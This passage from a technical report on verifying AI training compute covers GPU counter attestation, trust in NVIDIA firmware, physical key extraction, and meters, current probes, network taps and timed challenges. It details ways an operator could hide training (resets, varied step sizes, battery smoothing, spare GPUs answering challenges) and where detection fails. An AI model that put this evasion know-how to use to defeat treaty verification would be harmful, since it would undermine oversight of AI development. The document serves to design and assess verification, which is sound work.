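| Content of the record | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Running totals of tensor cycles, elapsed cycles, link traffic and energy | False fractions calculated on the server |
| The verifier's nonce and the time of the reading | Readings from an earlier job |
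| A sequence number and a count of resets | Missing records and concealed restarts |
| The chip's identity | Readings from a different GPU |
| Measurements of the firmware and settings | Readings from unapproved firmware |

The operator's server would still carry the record to the verifier. It could delay or withhold the record, but any change would invalidate the signature. Withholding one minute's record would achieve little, because the totals keep rising until a reset, so the next record would still include that minute's work.

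A reset could hide the work done since the last record, at most a minute's worth. At their peak 16-bit rate, 10,000 H100s do about 5.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a minute. Hiding 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit, would take about 1,700 resets of the whole cluster, and the signed reset count would reveal them.

DCGM and NVML don't keep a running total of traffic to the GPU's own memory, so NVIDIA would also have to add one, ideally with separate counts for reads and writes.

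The third requirement matters only if the analysis runs on the operator's server. If the GPU signs raw totals and the verifier compares them with the trace on its own computers, the operator has no analysis software to replace, but the verifier sees every reading. With the analysis on the operator's server, the verifier needs to receive only a pass or a fail, but that server's software must be verified.

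Hardware-enabled mechanisms are chip features that help verify or enforce rules. In a 2025 paper based on a workshop, O'Gara and colleagues discuss using them to report how much computing a cluster did and how it was configured. They leave open how best to build these features. Signed counter totals would fit this approach closely, since they show how much work was done without revealing the model or the data.

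In 2025, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed a more ambitious design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. An additional processor would monitor the AI chip and check that its use followed agreed rules. An enclosure would protect both from physical tampering, and outsiders would be able to inspect the processor's design. This would make a verifier less dependent on the chip maker's firmware, but it needs new hardware. NVIDIA might be able to add signed totals to existing chips through a firmware update, but only if the firmware can reach both the counters and the signing function. NVIDIA hasn't announced such an update.

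### Trust in the chip maker

NVIDIA designs the GPU, writes its firmware, certifies its key and publishes the reference values. It usually also runs the service that checks the attestation report. Customers can check reports locally when a site has no internet connection, but NVIDIA warns that local information on revoked certificates may be out of date. Another company's verification service may also depend on NVIDIA. Intel says its Trust Authority service forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service and returns an error if that service is unavailable.

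A cloud provider checking a tenant may accept this dependence, since it already trusts NVIDIA's chips with its business. It would be much harder to accept in an agreement between the United States and China. China would have to believe that an American company's firmware reported American training accurately, even if the US government wanted it to misreport. NVIDIA's signature on a special version of the firmware would look as valid as its signature on the normal one.

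Outside researchers have difficulty examining the system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes a lack of public specifications and reconstructs the design from scattered sources. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, call the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. They still found weaknesses. For example, their slides show that NVIDIA encrypts the contents of messages between the driver and the GPU's firmware but leaves some information about the message queue unencrypted. This finding concerns secrecy and doesn't show that anyone could forge a signed reading, but it suggests that a new counter channel would need outside review before rival states relied on it.

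A verifier can rely less on the chip maker by running known workloads and checking that the signed totals rise by the expected amount. This would expose firmware that always under-reports work, but not firmware that reports accurately until it receives a secret command, so the verifier would also want meters outside the chip.

### What signed readings would reveal

NVIDIA disables the counters to stop a server's owner from spying on a customer. This concern mostly disappears if the operator under inspection owns the server and runs only its own work, because it already knows what its GPUs are doing. The concern remains if the operator rents GPUs to others, since the tenants' activity would pass through the operator's server.

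The GPU could encrypt each record so that only the verifier could read it. Confidential mode and signed readings could then coexist if NVIDIA let its own firmware use the counters, which the mode now disables, while keeping the rest of the server locked out.

The verifier would still learn something about the tenants, and how much depends on how often the GPU reports. One total a minute gives 1,440 values a day for each counter, compared with 864 million at Nsight Systems' default sampling rate. Minute totals are enough to enforce a limit on total FLOP, but they would hide the repeating pattern of most training steps. A verifier who also receives a kernel trace learns much more from the trace because it contains the matrix dimensions, so parties that agree to share traces have little reason to reject minute totals on privacy grounds.

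### Physical attacks on the hardware

Confidential computing protects against software attacks and basic physical ones, such as recording traffic on the connection between the CPU and the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur list sophisticated physical attacks as outside its scope. This exclusion is reasonable for a customer renting from an established cloud provider, but it is a more serious limitation when the adversary is a government that owns the data centre and can take chips to a laboratory.

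In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, which describes a physical attack on the protected areas of Intel and AMD server processors. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they extracted keys that would let an attacker pass off false statements about a server as genuine. The attack targeted the CPU's memory, so it threatens the verified monitoring software more directly than it threatens a key inside the GPU. The H100's memory is in the same package as the chip, which makes its traffic harder to reach.

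Someone who extracted a GPU's key could sign any reading for that chip. Every GPU has a different key, so they would have to repeat the work for each one, but a small number might be enough. One hundred H100s running at their peak 16-bit rate would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 117 days, but would take 32 years to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the repealed US order. Physical security therefore matters more under a strict treaty than under rules aimed only at the largest training runs. Inspectors could examine a random sample of GPUs for signs of tampering. If 100 of 10,000 chips had been altered, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 63 percent of the time, so reliable detection would take a larger sample.

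Even when the chips are genuine, the verifier has to know that the GPUs that answered are the ones that did the work. Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at NVIDIA, describe the difficulty of binding separate components into one trusted system so that an attacker can't relay or substitute their answers. If the readings must account for all cycles on every GPU on the verifier's list, swapping readings between those GPUs doesn't hide any work, but the verifier still wouldn't detect an unlisted GPU.

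### Who would build it

NVIDIA has a commercial reason to avoid anything that resembles surveillance. When it announced its monitoring service in December 2025, it called the service optional and stated that its GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Foreign buyers could see a compulsory signed record of activity as tracking, and might prefer a competitor's chips that don't produce one.

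Some customers might want the feature, though. A tenant could use signed totals to confirm that a cloud provider supplied the computing it charged for, and a provider could use them to settle billing disputes. An operator could prove that it had stayed under a limit without giving inspectors its code.

Speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. On a server with Blackwell Ultra GPUs, NVIDIA found that full confidential computing slowed a large language model's text generation by 1 to 7.5 percent. Signing one short record a minute should slow the GPU far less, because it wouldn't have to encrypt all the data it exchanges with the server.

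## Checks made outside the GPU

An operator who controls the machines can falsify both the trace and the unsigned counter log so that they match. A verifier can get independent evidence from its own instruments, such as a power meter on the supply cable. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that fooling an external probe requires changing the work the GPU does.

None of these instruments measures tensor activity directly. Each measures something that should change along with certain counter readings.

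| Instrument | Where it acts | Counter readings it can check | Finest useful time resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter | Supply to a server, rack or building | Power, energy and the rhythm of activity | About half a second |
| Current probe | Power cables of one GPU | When the GPU was busy, and the rhythm within a training step | Less than a millisecond |
| Radio antenna | Beside the rack | Clock speed | Untested |
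| Network tap | Cables between servers | PCIe traffic to and from other servers | Individual packets |
| Timed challenge (a computation that the verifier sends and times) | The GPU itself | Tensor activity, ordinary arithmetic and memory in use | Seconds |

### Comparing a GPU's power reading with a plug meter

Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer with an RTX 5080, a consumer GPU, into a smart plug that measures power. They ran 49 workloads and recorded the plug's reading and NVML's reading once a second, which gave 13,571 pairs. The two readings in a pair were typically 78 milliseconds apart. For the idle machine and 12 ordinary workloads, the best-fitting line was

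wall power ≈ 0.97 × GPU power + 76 watts.

Each extra watt the GPU reported came with almost an extra watt at the wall, and the rest of the computer accounted for the 76 watts. The typical error around the line was 38 watts. A comparison this accurate would expose a GPU that reported 100 watts while drawing 600, but it could miss an understatement of 5 percent.

The other 36 workloads were attempts to disguise training. Some kept the computer's main processor busy, which widened the gap between wall power and GPU power to between 180 and 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work. NVML doesn't measure the main processor, so the extra load appeared only in the power measured at the wall. Honest programs can also load the processor heavily, so a wide gap is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove training.

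In this test, the meter covered only one GPU, and nobody falsified the GPU's readings. A rack meter covers dozens of GPUs, so it can check only their total power. If one GPU in a 12-kilowatt rack underreported its power by 500 watts, the reported total would be off by about 4 percent.

### How much tensor work a rack's energy allows

Suppose a rack holds 32 A100s, and the verifier's meter records 12 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in an hour. The verifier estimates that CPUs, fans and power-supply losses accounted for 3 to 4 kWh, so the GPUs used between 8 and 9 kWh.

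In their A100 measurements, Kimpson and colleagues found that large 16-bit matrix multiplications used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. Nine kWh is 32.4 million joules, so at the lowest cost the GPUs could have done at most

32.4 × 10⁶ / (1.10 × 10⁻¹²) ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

At their peak 16-bit rate, 32 A100s do about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in an hour. Average tensor activity therefore couldn't have exceeded about 0.82 at full clock speed, so a log showing 0.9 would include work that never ran. If every operation had used 2.19 picojoules, the limit would be 0.41.

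An operator hiding training would report too little activity instead. If the log reports 0.1, that much tensor work would use at most 2.2 kWh. The A100s in these tests drew up to about 100 watts when idle, which adds at most 3.2 kWh for the whole rack. Together these account for at most 5.4 kWh, so at least 2.6 kWh went to something else.

The meter can't show what used the rest of the energy. It might have been decode, because the measured multiplications needed little energy and memory traffic also uses some. But if the log is false, the energy would be enough for hidden 16-bit work at about 72% of the rack's capacity. At that rate, the rack would reach 10²² FLOP, the draft treaty's lower threshold, in about 16 days.

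A better meter would hardly help, because an error of 1 percent changes the total by only 0.12 kWh, while the energy per operation is uncertain by a factor of two. The verifier would learn more by rerunning the declared work on its own A100s and measuring the energy used. Kimpson and colleagues found that this energy differed by only 2 to 3 percent between cards of the same model. But they estimate that an operator could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5 by adjusting the chip's clock speed and voltage. They conclude that a verifier who doesn't know the clock speed gains almost nothing from rerunning the work. They took their measurements from the GPU's own energy total and didn't extend the calculation to many chips, so a real rack would add further uncertainty.

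### The rhythm of a data centre's power

A verifier can also look at how power changes over time, which doesn't require knowing the energy per operation. In a large training run, the GPUs alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls at the same rate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for finding this rhythm in readings from a meter on a rack or building. The length of a training step drifts during a run, so the method searches five minutes of readings for a slowly changing frequency.

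The tests used simulated power data. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs, with false alarms on 1 percent of five-minute windows without a main training run. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent.

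DCGM's default of one reading per second has the same weakness, so a verifier would need counter readings every 100 milliseconds to compare periodic patterns. If the meter showed a 0.9-second cycle while the counter log showed steady decode, the discrepancy would need an explanation.

Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm, and only large variations in the work per step were effective. The most effective version hid training in 73 percent of the five-minute windows. Over a full day, the method still detected 87 percent of these runs, with false alarms on about 0.1 percent of days. In a test with a small language model, this disguise required 93 percent more computing to reach the same result.

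These results depend on how realistic the simulation is. The researchers based the training part on published measurements but had to construct the inference part themselves. Real facilities also have other power cycles. For example, a single A100's power management produced a cycle that repeated every two to three seconds, which could trigger false alarms. An operator could flatten the load with batteries between the meter and the chips, but a meter on the batteries would show them charging and discharging in time with the training.

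### Current probes and antennas

Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current of a single H200, a later version of the H100 with more memory. They placed a coil around the GPU's power cables to sense the magnetic field of the changing current. They recorded 930 traces of five seconds each at 10 million samples per second. Of these, 680 came from 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each performing inference and three kinds of training. The other 250 came from 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU.

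Their classifier first separated AI work from other traces, then training from inference. It was 97 percent accurate on unseen models. The inference runs were forward passes with the same batch sizes as the training runs and no decode, which is close to the forward-only work that counter totals can hardly distinguish from training. The probe can distinguish training from inference because it shows changes within a step, including the optimizer update.

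The verifier doesn't need such a fast probe. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, accuracy was still about 95 percent. But the probe detects only changes in current, so it can't check a GPU's average power or total energy.

They then disguised training in four ways, which added 680 traces. For three of the disguises, a classifier fitted only to the other disguises detected at least 99 percent of the training. The fourth mixed inference with fine-tuning that changed only a small set of added weights, and the classifier detected between 48 and 88 percent of it. A separate test for the dip in current during the optimizer update raised the detection rate to at least 98 percent. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent.

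Kimpson later ran two of their classifiers on new recordings from the same model of GPU. The one trained on disguised examples flagged all the prefill as training. The other flagged only 2.4 percent of the prefill but missed all of one run in which training shared the GPU with inference. The 97 percent figure may therefore not hold in a different set-up, even on the same model of GPU.

Kimpson's own method learns only what the declared work looks like and flags everything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows containing training. In a day of continuous recording, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but less than half an hour of that was serving and the rest was idle. Kimpson used one small model on one GPU, and recordings from a single session didn't represent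 other days well. In one check, the method learned from a few minutes of recorded decode and then flagged 29 percent of the decode from other days. A data centre that served dozens of models would need recordings of each one, taken while inspectors made sure the operator wasn't training.

Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack could measure a GPU's clock speed, because circuits radiate at the frequency at which they switch. The verifier could then compare the measurement with the logged clock speed. The researchers didn't test the idea, and it isn't clear how well an antenna could distinguish the signals of dozens of GPUs in one rack.

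### Network taps and a design without trusted chips

Network taps copy the data that passes through the cables between servers, so they can check the PCIe readings of GPUs that exchange data through network cards. If many servers train copies of the 3-billion-parameter model together and each sends about 12 GB in every 0.6-second step, the taps would record about 20 GB per second from each server, or 72 TB an hour. A log that showed almost no PCIe traffic would then be hard to believe. The two totals wouldn't match exactly, since PCIe also carries copies between a GPU and its own server's memory. Taps also can't record NVLink traffic inside a server, so they would miss a training run on eight GPUs in one machine.

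Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes taps as the main source of evidence. The design assumes that both sides are states with the most advanced hacking abilities. It works as follows:

1. Simple, non-programmable taps record the traffic between servers and give the verifier only signed hashes of it. The operator keeps the original data.
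2. The verifier later picks a random sample of the hashes and asks the operator for the data behind them.
3. The operator enters that data into a secure computing environment with no outside connection, which can rerun the work.
4. The environment reports only what the two sides agreed in advance to disclose.

Neither side has to trust a digital chip made by the other. Several small devices from different suppliers calculate the same hashes, so a compromised device's hashes would not match the others. Guards, cameras and random inspections protect the cabling.

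This leaves on-chip readings only a minor role. Cankaya treats any chip as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the side relying on it made it, so a Chinese verifier couldn't rely on counters in an American data centre. Counters are best at measuring totals, such as the FLOP used for training, but Cankaya argues that totals aren't enough to enforce rules about which models may run and for what purposes.

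A verifier could still treat counter readings as claims to check. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a list in which the operator states what each stretch of traffic contained, and the system doesn't rely on that list being true. The verifier could similarly use a counter log to choose which hours to sample. If the log were false, the operator would have one more statement to defend.

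### Timed challenges

Timed challenges use the GPU as its own test instrument. The verifier sends random inputs for a calculation and measures how long the GPU takes to return the correct answer. A GPU that is busy with other work takes longer. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared and colleagues tested four kinds of challenge:

| Challenge | What the GPU has to do | What slows the answer |
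|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Search for an input whose hash meets a target | Heavy use of ordinary arithmetic units and memory |
| Delay function | Square large numbers in long chains that it can't shorten by working in parallel | Heavy use of ordinary arithmetic units |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply large matrices until a result meets a target | Heavy use of the tensor cores |
| Memory residency | Calculate a hash from random data already stored in the GPU's memory | Having moved the data out to make room for other work |

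On a T4, running a language model slowed the first two challenges, and a 7-billion-parameter model slowed proof of work more than a 1.1-billion-parameter one did. On an H100, larger models also delayed the matrix challenge more. The matrix challenge comes closer than any other outside check to testing tensor activity, because it would compete with the hidden work for the same units.

A verifier learns little from a single answer, though, because solving times for the matrix challenge varied randomly, with a standard deviation about as large as the average. The verifier would need about 100 solutions to estimate the average to within 10 percent. Each attempt multiplied two 32,768 × 32,768 matrices, which takes an H100 at least 71 milliseconds, so 100 solutions would take at least seven seconds.

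The memory test gave clearer results. Monfared and colleagues stored 60 GB of random data in an H100's memory. Moving the data to the server's main memory delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds. A 72-billion-parameter model forced some of the data out of the GPU's memory and caused a visible delay.

This could directly test the decode declaration in the earlier example. With 60 GB occupied, an 80 GB H100 has about 20 GB left, enough for the 3-billion-parameter model and 32 conversations. Training the same model with Adam in the usual formats needs about 36 GB for the weights, gradients and running averages alone. The operator would have to keep some of that off the GPU, which would slow training.

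The first three challenges used extra power and slowed a language model running on the same GPU. The memory test hardly slowed the model, but it took up three-quarters of the GPU's memory, which few operators would want to give up. Monfared and colleagues didn't set formal thresholds or measure rates of false alarms and missed detections. They state that the challenges don't prove what a GPU computed, and that any real system would have to deal with privacy, large numbers of chips and operators who adapt.

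The challenges also can't show which GPU answered. Monfared and colleagues propose identifying a GPU's model from small differences in rounding, but another GPU of the same model would pass. An operator could use a spare GPU to answer challenges meant for a busy one unless the verifier challenged all the GPUs at once.

### Cost, secrets and remaining gaps

Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept verification only if it costs less than 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. A meter on each rack could plausibly stay within that limit. Current probes would be harder to deploy, because every GPU needs one, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that inspectors would have to stay on site. At Kimpson's sampling rate of about 200,000 per second, 10,000 probes would also produce about 345 TB a day, so the analysis would probably have to happen inside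 the data centre.

These instruments could also expose the operator's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals to recover the structure and weights of neural networks, as well as users' text. A verifier could reduce the risk by using a slower probe, since accuracy changed little at lower sampling rates. Cankaya suggests that radio and sound sensors, which the design uses only to catch secret transmissions, should send the verifier nothing but an alarm. The operator would also receive a copy of everything the taps send out and could check it for stolen data.

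Meters and probes, like counters, can't show who used a model or why, and they can't detect an undeclared site. Rerunning sampled work, as Cankaya proposes, would help show who used a model or why, but it wouldn't help detect undeclared sites.

A mismatch could come from a hidden training run, a faulty sensor or an error in the analysis, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. Cankaya warns that the system loses its deterrent effect if operators can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as cheating. The two sides therefore need to agree in advance on a procedure in which the operator discloses more at each stage until they can establish the cause. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but doesn't by itself show that anyone broke the rules.
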